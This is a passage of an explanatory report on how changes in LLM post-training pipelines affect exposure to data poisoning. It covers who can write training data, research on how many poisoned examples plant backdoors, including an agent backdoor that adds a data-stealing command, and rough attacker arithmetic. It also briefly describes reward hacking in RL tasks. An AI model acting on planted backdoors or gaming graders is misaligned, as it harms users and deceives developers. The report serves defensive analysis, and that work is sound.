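# How changes in post-training pipelines are shifting exposure to data poisoning

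## What post-training is and how its data can be poisoned

Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining and shapes a language model into an assistant or agent. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous corpus, much of it from the web. The pretrained model can continue a passage fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers train it further on much smaller sets of examples, judgements and tasks. In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately adds or alters training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Post-training data is an attractive target because it directly affects how the model behaves. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), an attacker who corrupts instruction data can manipulate a model's safety behaviour with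 some precision.

### What one training item looks like at each stage

Recipes vary between developers and the stages overlap, but supervised fine-tuning usually comes first, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026). It trains a model to imitate example responses. Each example pairs a prompt with a response, such as a request to explain a clause in a lease and a clear explanation of it. The writer of the response may be a contractor, an employee or a larger "teacher" model, whose output counts as synthetic data. Training makes the response more probable given the prompt, so whoever writes it directly decides what the model copies.

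Preference training comes next. One item is a prompt, two or more responses that the model itself generated, and a judgement about which is better. The judge may be a person or, in AI feedback, another model. Many developers use these judgements to train a reward model, which predicts how good a response is. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models, trained theirs so that the gap between two scores gives the odds of a person preferring one response to the other. If the scores are r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that A wins is

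P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Each recorded preference raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's, by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the reward model already gave to the recorded choice. A reversed label therefore moves the scores most when the reward model strongly favours the better response. If the model gives that response a 90% chance of being preferred, 1 − p is 0.1 for a correct label and 0.9 for a reversed one, so the reversed label moves the scores nine times as much.

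The developer then has the language model answer new prompts, scores the answers with the reward model, and trains the language model to produce answers that score higher. Nobody labels these answers by hand, so an error that the reward model learned from its training rankings can affect the language model's behaviour on prompts that no annotator saw.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is used in subjects where answers can be tested more reliably than by preference. Each training item pairs a problem with a fixed check, such as a mathematics question with its known answer or a programming task with tests that the code must pass. The model produces several attempts, and a program scores each one, for instance +1 for success and −1 for failure. No one writes responses for the model to learn from. The people who set the problems and write the checks still influence what it learns,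 because a faulty check rewards faulty work.

Agent training teaches a model to act through tools such as a browser or a command line, using methods from the earlier stages. For imitation, each training item is a trajectory, the record of what an agent observed and did in one attempt at a task. For reinforcement learning, each item is a task inside an RL environment (the simulated workplace, with its tools and files) together with a grader, the program or model that scores the attempt. For example, if the task is to repair a broken billing program, the environment holds a copy of the code and its documentation, and the grader runs tests on the result. Engineers, subject specialists, outside companies and other models can all contribute to such an item. It also has more parts than a question and answer, and in each part somebody writes something that the model will read or that will decide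 its reward.

### Poisoning and backdoors

The US standards agency, NIST (2025), defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. In post-training, "data" has to include feedback, because an attacker may alter only the ranking of responses used in preference training. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) includes altered feedback in its definition.

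A backdoor is a behaviour planted in training that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, the trigger, which might be an unusual word or phrase. In one set of experiments in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to refuse harmful requests in general but to comply when the trigger followed the request. They measured how often the planted behaviour appeared with the trigger (the attack success rate) and how normally the model behaved without it. Normal behaviour without the trigger matters as much to an attacker as the success rate, because a developer who tests the model before release does not know the trigger, and ordinary tests will probably not contain it. Those tests are more likely to detect poisoning without a backdoor, which degrades or biases a model regardless of the input.

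Poisoning is different from prompt injection, though people often confuse them. NIST describes prompt injection as an attack that exploits the mixing of untrusted text with a prompt from a more trusted party, such as the designer of an application. For example, an agent in use reads a web page with a hidden instruction and obeys it. This doesn't change the model's parameters, so it doesn't affect users whose agents never read that page. Poisoning does change the parameters, so every user gets the altered model. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), guidance that New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre issued jointly with agencies in several other countries, notes that poisoned data can also carry an indirect prompt injection.

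Data theft is also distinct from poisoning. A thief copies a company's data, or gets a finished model to reveal what it was trained on, but neither act changes what any model learns. An intruder needs write access to poison a dataset, so the first thing to establish about a break-in at a company that handles training data is whether the intruder could change the data or only read it.

Training data can also be bad without an attacker. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's account of an early assistant, reports that crowdworkers often preferred responses with web links that did not work, and so rewarded a simple kind of falsehood. NCSC-NZ lists low-quality data as a separate risk and marks it "not an intentional attack". The damage to the model can look the same. But a check that works well against mistakes may do little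 against sabotage, because an attacker, unlike a careless annotator, changes tactics when the developer tightens its checks.

### Exposure

Exposure means how easily an attacker can get enough harmful data into training. It depends on three things.

The people who can write into the data include those who supply responses, rankings, prompts, task files or graders, and those who can alter a record after someone else has made it. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from US, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, warns that data needs protection against insiders from the moment a developer takes it in. It also recommends holding user feedback to the same security standards as other training data.

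One writer's influence depends partly on their share of the items and partly on what the training procedure does with each item, as the arithmetic of reversed preferences shows. Share may matter less than expected, since Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples an attack needs hardly grows with the size of the dataset.

Before training on data, a developer can vet the people who write it, inspect the items, have several people label the same item, or trace where a dataset came from. NCSC-NZ recommends holding external data on isolated systems and testing it before use. It also cautions that checksums, short codes used to detect changes to a file, can confirm that a dataset matches what its source published but cannot detect tampering before publication.

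None of this measures how likely an attack is. A pipeline can be wide open and attract nobody.

### A baseline from 2022, and four kinds of attacker

Two pipelines described in early 2022 provide a simple baseline for comparing later changes. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. The contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 training prompts and ranked between four and nine model responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Reinforcement learning used another 31,000 prompts without human labels. Anthropic's crowdworkers, most of them from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, held conversations with a model and chose the better of two responses at each turn. Neither paper reports an attempt at sabotage or a test of what a saboteur could have done, so what follows about attackers is inferred from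 how the pipelines were set up.

In 2022, an outsider who controlled web content had few ways to poison post-training data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) makes the general point that anyone can place poisoned text on the web for pretraining to pick up, whereas poisoning the later stages requires access to some later part of the pipeline. Even so, web content could reach InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage indirectly, because the team mixed in pretraining text to stop the model from losing skills. Outsiders have more opportunity when a developer fine-tunes on public datasets. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* names open-source contributors and crowdsourcing as common sources of instruction data that is hard to vet. The InstructGPT team used public task collections only to train models for comparison.

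An ordinary user could contribute prompts, but not responses or rankings. OpenAI drew on what customers typed into its Playground, a web page for trying out models, after telling them that it might train on their prompts. It removed near-duplicates and capped each user at 200 prompts, or about 0.6% of the ranking set; the average customer supplied about five. The cap would not stop someone with many accounts, although for most of the project OpenAI admitted users from a waiting list. Limiting users to prompts was a real restraint because the documented poisonings that NIST lists, including those of Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016 and Google's Gmail spam filter, all affected systems that kept updating on what users sent them.

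This baseline was most open to attack by a contractor. Contractors wrote the fine-tuning answers and 89% of the prompts, so they controlled both halves of most items. If 40 people shared the work equally, each wrote about 320 answers and ranked the responses to about 830 prompts. Training passed over every written answer 16 times. At Anthropic, roughly 20 prolific workers had produced about 80% of the data when the company reviewed them, an average of about 4% each.

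InstructGPT contractors had less control over the training data when they ranked responses than when they wrote answers. Customers supplied 80% of the prompts for ranking, and the model wrote the responses. To plant a backdoor through rankings, a contractor needed a trigger in the prompt and a false ranking on the same item. That meant using the 20% of prompts that contractors wrote or finding an accomplice among the customers. In Anthropic's setup, by contrast, the same worker wrote the message and picked the winning response.

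OpenAI and Anthropic mostly checked the people who labeled their data, rather than the individual labels. OpenAI screened candidates by comparing their rankings and their flagging of sensitive text with those of its researchers, using a soft threshold of 75% agreement. This test selects for skill and good judgement, which a competent saboteur also has. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons, so there was usually no second label that could expose a false one. When more than one contractor labeled the same comparison, they agreed about 73% of the time. Anthropic chose its regular workers by spot-checking how well they wrote and did not filter them on the quality of their labels. It later found that they agreed with its researchers only about 63% of the time, when coin-flipping would give 50%. Honest labelers disagreed so often that a deliberately false label would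 be hard to notice.

Ouyang and colleagues ran one test comparing groups of contractors. They trained reward models on the choices of four fifths of the workforce, and accuracy fell only from 72.4% on those contractors to 69.6% on the rest. Such a test could expose a group with unusual preferences overall, but it would be poor at detecting a backdoor, which leaves ordinary preferences unchanged. It remains uncertain how hard it is to get a saboteur hired. Souly and colleagues consider infiltration by contractors possible but say its feasibility has been studied less than that of poisoning through the web.

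The remaining attacker controls or has broken into a data vendor, a company that sells labelled data, demonstrations, tasks or RL environments to model developers. In 2022 the vendors in these two pipelines mainly supplied people, while OpenAI's team wrote the instructions and answered contractors' questions in a shared chat room. A hostile insider at such a vendor could have directed accomplices to the job. If labels also passed through the vendor's own systems, the insider could have changed the work of many honest people at once, without passing a screening test or being limited to one worker's share of 2.5% or 4%.

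Since then, developers have turned to teacher models, AI judges, purchased environments, recorded agent runs and live users for much of what those contractors once wrote. A single change can increase one of the three parts of exposure and reduce another. For example, replacing 40 contractors with one teacher model removes 40 people who might cheat, but it also means that every answer comes from one source. The question is which changes since 2022 have made it easier for each of these attackers to get enough harmful data into training, and which have made it harder.

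## What the industry record shows about where the data now comes from

People still contribute to post-training in large numbers, but much of their work has changed. In 2022, contractors mainly wrote and ranked answers. Now many write tasks and the rules for scoring them, and the model produces the answers. According to *GTM Associate*, a job advertisement from the data vendor Mercor, more than 30,000 experts in the company's network together earn over $3 million a day. Mercor supplies several developers, so its headcount isn't directly comparable with the 40 contractors who worked on InstructGPT, but it suggests that models haven't simply replaced people.

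Developers that keep their models' parameters private do not publish their data mixtures, so how much of a leading model's training uses any one source is mostly unknown. The share of training devoted to post-training also seems to vary between companies. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) argue that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same pretrained model, so that 18 months of improvement came from post-training alone. By contrast, they estimate that Google used less than 5% as much computing power to post-train Gemini 2.5 Pro as to pretrain it. These are outsiders' estimates from January 2026, and both companies have since released newer models.

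### Purchased tasks and environments

The most detailed account of the market for RL environments comes from Barber and Denain, who questioned 18 people for the research organisation Epoch AI, half in calls and half in writing. The respondents worked at startups that build environments, leading labs and newer model developers. Founders who sell environments have a reason to exaggerate demand, so their growth forecasts warrant some caution. Their price estimates are more credible because a founder and a researcher on the buying side both said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000.

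Barber and Denain describe one environment that imitates Excel. A task might be to produce a table of revenue by region, which the grader would compare with a reference solution. Such an environment can support hundreds of tasks, so its builder writes material that the model will encounter hundreds of times. Coding environments more often hold a single task, because setting up a copy of a software project is fairly cheap.

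Startups build many of these products. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 such companies, almost all with fewer than 20 employees and at most three main customers. Some hire overseas developers to copy the interfaces of sites such as DoorDash. Older data vendors, including Surge, Handshake and Turing, used to sell mainly human-labelled data but now sell environments too. Mercor bought Deeptune, an environment builder, in July 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*, 2026). Barber and Denain think it likely that software companies with AI partnerships, such as Shopify and Stripe, often help create environments or tasks, but they do not know the details of these partnerships.

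Software engineers usually build the environment, but Kourabi and Patel describe how labs also hire doctors, lawyers, finance professionals and other specialists through data vendors. These contractors design tasks, write expected solutions, specify how to reward the model and sometimes grade its work. A developer at one company and a specialist at another can therefore both work on an item before it reaches the lab. In InstructGPT's pipeline, by contrast, one contractor usually wrote an entire fine-tuning example. Splitting the work gives more people a chance to alter an item, though each has less control over it.

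Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter, according to Barber and Denain. Tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000 each, so $1 million would buy between 500 and 5,000 of them. Especially complex software tasks can cost $20,000, though this is rare. Copies of ordinary websites cost about $20,000 each, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as the workplace chat program Slack. Mechanize, a company that builds coding environments, estimates that developers spend around $2,400 on computing for each task during reinforcement learning. That is more than most tasks cost to buy, so developers have a financial reason to inspect tasks before training on them.

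Interviewees mostly described checks for faulty tasks. Their chief worry was reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the work. For instance, a model asked to fix a bug might find a later version of the code that already contains the fix. Builders revise graders many times to prevent this. Buyers also want evidence that a task is possible, such as at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and sometimes ask a second person to solve it without seeing the answer. A saboteur's task could pass all these checks if it worked properly and its grader was sound. None of the interviewees quoted in the study described a search for deliberate sabotage, although a lab might have good reasons not to disclose one.

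Supervising the contractors is harder still. One researcher at a newer developer asked how a company can make sure that they are "not just using LLMs". If contractors paste in a chatbot's output, data that the developer expected to be human-written is actually synthetic, and comes from a teacher model that the developer did not choose and may not be able to identify.

Some developers are moving this work in-house. One founder told Barber and Denain that there had been "substantially more in-housing" recently. Labs that do so avoid paying a vendor's margin and keep their training priorities confidential, and in a few fields, such as AI research, they already have the expertise. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is building its own human data team and that xAI has advertised for its own "AI tutors" since it launched. Bringing the work in-house removes the vendor's staff and computer systems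 from the chain, though the lab must still vet the people it hires. Anthropic, by contrast, seems to rely on outside vendors. Kourabi and Patel believe that it uses more than a dozen environment companies and requires most of them to build on particular sandbox frameworks, the software that isolates each environment. They say the rule helps Anthropic manage many suppliers, and a common format would presumably also make the environments easier to inspect.

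### Tasks made from public code

Published methods show how developers can also produce coding tasks automatically. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a collection of tasks whose makers started with about 450,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 30,000 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The makers' program kept only accepted changes that came with a clear enough description of the problem, affected more than one file and added or altered tests. A language model then read each project's files and wrote instructions for installing it. The program ran the tests before and after each change, and kept the task if at least one test failed beforehand, every failing test passed afterwards and no passing test began to fail. This left 21,336 tasks, fewer than one in twenty of the original pull requests.

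SWE-smith, another published method, has a language model write more of the data. A model installs a project, and SWE-smith then adds bugs to it by asking a model to introduce subtle errors, making mechanical edits such as removing a loop, having a model undo real past fixes, or combining several bugs into a harder problem. It keeps a bug if at least one existing test breaks. Kourabi and Patel think leading labs probably combine the two methods on private code, but this is their inference.

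DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that releases its models' parameters, used 24,667 coding tasks drawn from GitHub to train its V3.2 model, according to Kourabi and Patel. At the prices Barber and Denain report, the same number of purchased tasks would have cost between about $5 million and $49 million. Spending is therefore a poor guide to how much of a developer's data is purchased. The news site The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year, but we can infer little from that about what share of its training would use purchased tasks.

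These recipes give outsiders a route into post-training that InstructGPT's pipeline did not. Anyone can publish a project on GitHub and accept their own changes to it. The filters that Kourabi and Patel list check whether a change works and has a good description, but not who wrote it. Rejecting 95% of candidates makes an arbitrary change unlikely to get through, but an attacker who has read the recipe could write a change to fit. A developer could respond by using only well-known projects, where an attacker would have to persuade a maintainer to accept the change.

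Tests also cannot grade everything. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the same tests even though some reflect better design decisions. For such work, the grader may be a language model that compares each attempt with a rubric, a written list of what a good answer contains. According to Kourabi and Patel, people still wrote most rubrics in January 2026, and Mercor was a major producer of them. A startup called the LLM Data Company was trying to have models write rubrics as well. Either way, the rubric's writer influences the score of every attempt graded with it, whereas a contractor's ranking in 2022 covered at most nine responses.

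### Recorded agent runs

Environments produce training data as well as scores, because developers can save an agent's successful runs for fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning needs several attempts at the same task with different results for the model to learn from, whereas fine-tuning can use one good run. That makes fine-tuning practical when good runs are easy to produce but a reliable grader is hard to build. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs behind the frontier tend to prefer fine-tuning because large-scale reinforcement learning is difficult to set up.

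Kourabi and Patel report that labs keep the records of earlier runs and feed them into various stages of training, including mid-training, an intermediate stage after general pretraining. They say OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites to train its ChatGPT Agent and pools data from its different projects in this way. Labs also reuse the copied websites for later models. Something harmful in a purchased environment could therefore still affect training through the saved runs after the developer has stopped using the environment. The companies that sell environments may not know about this reuse. When Barber and Denain asked one founder how much customers used the products to generate example runs and how much they used them for reinforcement learning, the founder said it would be "pretty hard to answer".

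### Work records from real companies

A simulated office needs realistic contents, and in 2026 data vendors and developers were buying them from real companies. 财联社's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, explains the appeal with the example of an employee who cannot log in to a website. The support ticket records the problem, engineers discuss the cause in a chat, an email contains the solution, and the code history shows the change that fixed it. Together, these records show an agent how people did the job, which the open web rarely does. Eight days after the startup Warmly announced its sale to the software company HubSpot, Mercor offered it up to $300,000 for such records, but Warmly's founder refused.

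Other founders have agreed to sell their companies' data. MIT Technology Review reported in October that SimpleClosure, a firm that helps startups shut down, had handled over 150 deals through a data-selling platform it launched in April. One founder received roughly $25,000 for his failed company's code and expected around $15,000 more for its workplace files, according to Newsroom America's summary of the report, *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). Surge buys such material to build environments where agents practise tasks. No company has released tests that compare training on real records with the alternatives, so these prices reflect what buyers hope the data will do. SpaceX, itself an AI developer, has also discussed buying defunct startups' customer records to train its Grok models, according to Constantin's *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled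 startups to train its AI models* (2026).

The largest sale on record is of internal data from Spirit Airlines, which stopped flying in May 2026. Google won the data at a bankruptcy auction with a bid of $10 million, ahead of Mercor's $7.5 million (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (2026) cites a court filing that lists about 100 million emails and 500 million chat messages, along with financial databases, audits and project documents. A filing released in November raised the number of emails to about 1.9 billion, according to the SmarterArticles blog post *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026), but even the lower count is too large for anyone to read the archive item by item.

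A judge approved the sale on November 17, after Google accepted conditions that the flight attendants' union had sought. According to Smalley (2026), in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*, the sale excludes medical, drug-testing and disciplinary records, Google must remove identifying details from the rest and not try to restore them, and an independent assessor must review the result. These conditions protect employees' privacy, but they don't require anyone to look for records that somebody altered or added. Removing identifying details also changes the files, so a checksum of an original file will no longer match the version used in training.

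In an archive like Spirit's, poisoning at the time of writing seems unlikely, because the airline's employees presumably wrote most of their messages with no idea that an AI developer would buy them. Poisoning is more plausible between the decision to sell and the handover, when someone with access to the files knows where they are going. An active company that plans to sell its records has much longer to prepare. Data brokers now approach such companies, offering one-time fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million in the pitches that WIRED reviewed, according to Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026). The brokers also cite more than $45 billion in spending by labs on private data, but they are trying to close a sale. Google has also approached suppliers directly, SmarterArticles notes. In June 2026 it invited some developers of popular Android apps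 to sell it their code, including archived projects, so a developer who accepts knows the buyer before handing over the files.

### Conversations and work from users

Users were already contributing prompts in 2022, and developers still collect them. PolitiFact reports that Google collects the prompts, photos and videos that people enter into its Gemini apps. A Google spokesperson told the site that the company does not use this information to train AI when registered users are under 13. Such statements and terms of service set out what a company may do with users' data, but not how much of it enters training or whether it is used as prompts, ratings or examples to imitate.

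Companies whose products people use for work can collect more than prompts from their users. Barber and Denain note that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, can turn user data into training tasks. Kourabi and Patel say that selected user data enabled Cursor and its rival Windsurf to train competitive models without a large lab's resources. Google can observe how hundreds of millions of people use its document and spreadsheet software. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel expected Google to train Gemini on that behaviour eventually, but thought internal politics would slow it down.

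### Five sources and their exposure

The table below compares the five newer sources on the three parts of exposure. It groups purchased work records with environments because vendors build environments from them. The entries are inferences from how developers collect the data, since none of the accounts above includes a test of an attack.

| Source | Who can write into it | What one writer can influence | Checks described in public |
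|---|---|---|---|
| Data written by models | The teacher's developer, people who write its prompts or the material it reads, and contractors who secretly use a chatbot | Potentially a large part of a dataset, if one teacher writes most of it | Automatic tests for code; few details for other text |
| AI judges | The judge's developer and the authors of its rubrics | Every attempt that the judge scores | Repeated revision of graders to stop reward hacking |
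| Purchased tasks and environments | Vendor staff, specialist contractors, and authors or sellers of code and work records | From one task to hundreds that share an environment | Trial attempts, second solvers and, for Spirit's records, privacy review |
| Recorded agent runs | The model that acts, and anyone who wrote what it reads during the run | Examples that later models may imitate directly | Selection of successful runs |
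| Live users | Anyone with an account, within the provider's limits | Usually a small share each, unless one person controls many accounts | Few details of how companies filter the data |

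## How many poisoned examples an attack needs, and who can supply them

An attacker who can write to a dataset still has to get enough poisoned examples into it. For backdoors, most of the evidence points to a requirement closer to a fixed number of examples than to a fixed share of the training data. Researchers used to express the requirement as a share, which made large datasets look safe. If an attack needs 1% of the data, growing the dataset from 10,000 items to 1,000,000 raises the requirement from 100 poisoned items to 10,000. If the attack needs a fixed 100 items, that growth doesn't make it harder, and may make it easier, because a larger dataset usually has more contributors and gets less inspection per item.

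### Why the count can matter more than the share

A model learns in steps, each of which adjusts its parameters to fit one batch of examples. A batch with a poisoned example strengthens the link between the trigger and the planted behaviour. Clean examples weaken that link only slowly, because they almost never contain the trigger. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of steps that include poisoned data to learn the behaviour. In their experiments, an attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell in the same batch.

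Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, offer a simple formula for the strength of a backdoor, L, on a scale from 0 to 1:

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qm))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples and m the number of clean ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour, and q is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. If they resemble them at all, the last term shrinks towards zero as clean data accumulates, and L approaches 1/(1 + c/p), which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. With c set to 1,500 for illustration, the ceiling on L is 0.25 for 500 poisoned examples and 0.77 for 5,000.

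The formula also implies that clean data can strengthen a backdoor, as Clarke and colleagues observed. To make their poisoned examples, they instructed a model to answer in German and had it write lists of numbers in response to prompts that each contained a particular user name. A model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists from prompts without the name, the fine-tuned model answered in German to 72% of prompts that contained it. The ordinary lists apparently taught the model to associate German with the name rather than with number lists in general. A developer who tests a purchased dataset by training on it alone could therefore miss a backdoor that appears once the dataset is combined with a larger amount of other data.

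The fixed count is only approximate, however. In the same setup, 400 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones had no effect. With 500, adding clean data weakened the backdoor once the average batch held less than one poisoned example.

The poisoned share of the training data matters when the attacker wants to make a model worse in general. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted varying fractions of pretraining text and found that quality on ordinary text fell as the poisoned fraction rose. Without a trigger to separate poisoned data from clean data, every clean example counteracts the damage.

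### What Souly and colleagues tested

The best-known result comes from pretraining. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that made them produce gibberish after a trigger. Larger models were trained on more data, up to about 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the backdoor, but 100 were too few. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

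Their fine-tuning experiments bear more directly on post-training. To test the backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, the team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 items. The attack's success rate still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch from English to German. Whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 items in total, the attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success. Formulas the team fitted to these results imply that a hundredfold increase in data raises the number of poisoned examples needed by only about three for Llama and five for GPT-3.5, though they caution that other formulas could fit as well.

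The developer's settings mattered more than the size of the dataset. With 1,000 items, lowering the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, raised the number of poisoned examples needed for GPT-3.5 from 20 to 90. The order of the data also mattered, because when all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, enough clean data afterwards reduced the attack's success almost to zero. Training the poisoned GPT-3.5 on 100 German questions with English answers cut the backdoor's success to below 30%, but a developer would have to know or guess the planted behaviour to choose these examples.

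Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, found a similar threshold of about 50 poisoned examples in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 items, using 1-billion- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models. They assume the attacker is a contractor, annotator or dataset provider who can add examples but can't touch the training process. None of the poisoned examples contained a harmful answer, so a filter for harmful answers would probably miss them. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model took fewer poisoned examples to backdoor than a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family, so larger models may need fewer.

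### Harder behaviours need more examples

Producing gibberish and switching language are easy to teach, because the model makes the same simple change whatever the prompt is about. Anthropic, which took part in the study by Souly and colleagues, limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". An attacker who wants a model to give slightly worse legal advice to one company's customers has to teach a behaviour that varies with the question.

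*PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on particular tasks, shows how much the target matters. Ten poisoned examples containing seven different years led models to insert an average of 39 different years into their answers. Ten examples with people's names did not generalise in the same way, presumably because there are far more names than years. Longer answers were also harder to poison.

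Backdooring an agent's behaviour can require many more poisoned examples. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, fine-tuned an agent to add a data-stealing command to its normal work when a trigger was present. Across 161 training runs, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data. It became common from about 1,000, over ten times the 50 to 90 that GPT-3.5 needed. Whether the backdoor took hold still depended more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data. But when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the backdoored agents also misbehaved without the trigger, which would make them easier to catch.

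The gap is even wider when the poison enters during pretraining and has to survive clean post-training. In one experiment in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, with about 500,000 poisoned documents, an agent ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 20% of test prompts. With 2,500 documents, ten times the number that was enough for gibberish, the figure was 1.4%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the exact values are uncertain. It is not yet known whether an attacker could plant flaws tailored to each program that a coding agent edits.

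The fixed-count pattern therefore seems to apply more widely than any particular count. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), 100 poisoned examples designed to make a model reveal its training data worked about equally well in datasets of 2,500 and 10,000 items. The attack extracted only around 6 to 7% of the targeted data almost word for word. Neither I nor an attacker can be sure that the number needed for a subtle behaviour is anywhere near 250.

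### From attempts to training examples

Many poisoned examples never reach training. A simple calculation estimates how many do:

examples reaching training = attempts × chance of collection × chance of surviving filters and rewriting

An attack becomes plausible when the result exceeds the number that the planted behaviour needs. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured these chances for comments on web pages. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that developers use for pretraining, and found comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced comments in saved copies of pages with poisoned text. They then processed the copies with the tools behind Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset. The step that extracts a page's text kept 71.9% of the poisoned comments,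 and 5.5% of those passed the filters for language, quality and other features. Multiplying the three gives

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the dataset must try to post on about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automation. Skipping pages without comments reduces that number to about 6,300. Both figures assume that the crawler visits each page after the comment appears. About 23% of the comment pages that the team catalogued accept posts without an account.

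Comparing these figures with the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' study probably makes the attack look easier than it is, because those documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while the comments averaged about 38 words. Gibberish is also less likely to survive rewriting. When Graf and colleagues had a model rewrite the pages, only 1.2% of the gibberish remained, compared with 65% of plain false claims. Even when poison reaches pretraining, later fine-tuning can weaken its effect. In Graf and colleagues' largest model, poisoned text raised the preference for an attacker's chosen brand by 19 percentage points, but clean fine-tuning reduced the effect to 2.6 points.

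### A contractor compared with a web commenter

A contractor makes far fewer attempts, but the developer has already agreed to collect the work. Suppose a fine-tuning set has 100,000 tasks and one contractor writes 300 of them, or 0.3%. If the attack must poison 1% of the set, it needs 1,000 tasks, so the contractor would need three equally productive accomplices. If it needs 90 examples, the upper figure for GPT-3.5, the contractor can manage alone even if checks remove 70% of the poisoned tasks. For a backdoor that needs 750 examples, the contractor would need at least two accomplices.

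At Graf and colleagues' rate, a web commenter would have to try to poison about 67,000 pages to get 90 into a dataset, and the text would enter the pretraining data rather than the fine-tuning set. But the commenter can stay anonymous and automate the work, while a contractor has to get hired and leaves a record of who wrote each task.

Small, expensive datasets give each contractor even more influence. If a developer replaces 1,000 casual workers who each write 10 examples with 20 specialists who each write 100, it has 20 people to vet instead of 1,000, and 2,000 examples to inspect instead of 10,000. But a casual worker would have needed eight accomplices to supply 90 poisoned examples, while one specialist could supply them alone.

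Repetition may add to that influence, since developers often train on small datasets several times. Clarke and colleagues found that training a model on 5,000 poisoned examples ten times each worked nearly as well as training it on 50,000 different ones once. If that holds more widely, a specialist could succeed with fewer than 90 distinct examples.

A developer can limit any one person's influence by capping how much each person contributes, but the cap should be a fixed number, not a percentage. If OpenAI had set its cap of 200 prompts per customer as 0.6% of the data instead, one person could supply 6,000 items to a dataset of 1,000,000.

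For closed pipelines, the largest uncertainty is the chance that a poisoned example survives filtering. If filters passed only 5.5% of the contractor's 300 tasks, as Dolma 3's did with extracted comments, about 17 would reach training, too few for most of the attacks above. If they passed 90%, 270 would reach training. The tasks may also pass or fail together. A filter that recognises what they have in common could remove all 300, while a reviewer who misses the pattern once may miss it every time. A developer could measure its own survival rate by having trusted contractors submit harmless marked examples and counting how many reach the final training set.

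## Experiments on data written by models

When a model writes the answers that another model learns from, contractors and web authors lose the most direct way to poison those answers. They can still poison the first model (the teacher) and hope that the second (the student) learns the behaviour from it. In experiments, ordinary poison often fails to pass from teacher to student, but poison designed to spread can pass, and so can a preference that the operator gives the teacher.

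### Why ordinary poison often stops at the teacher

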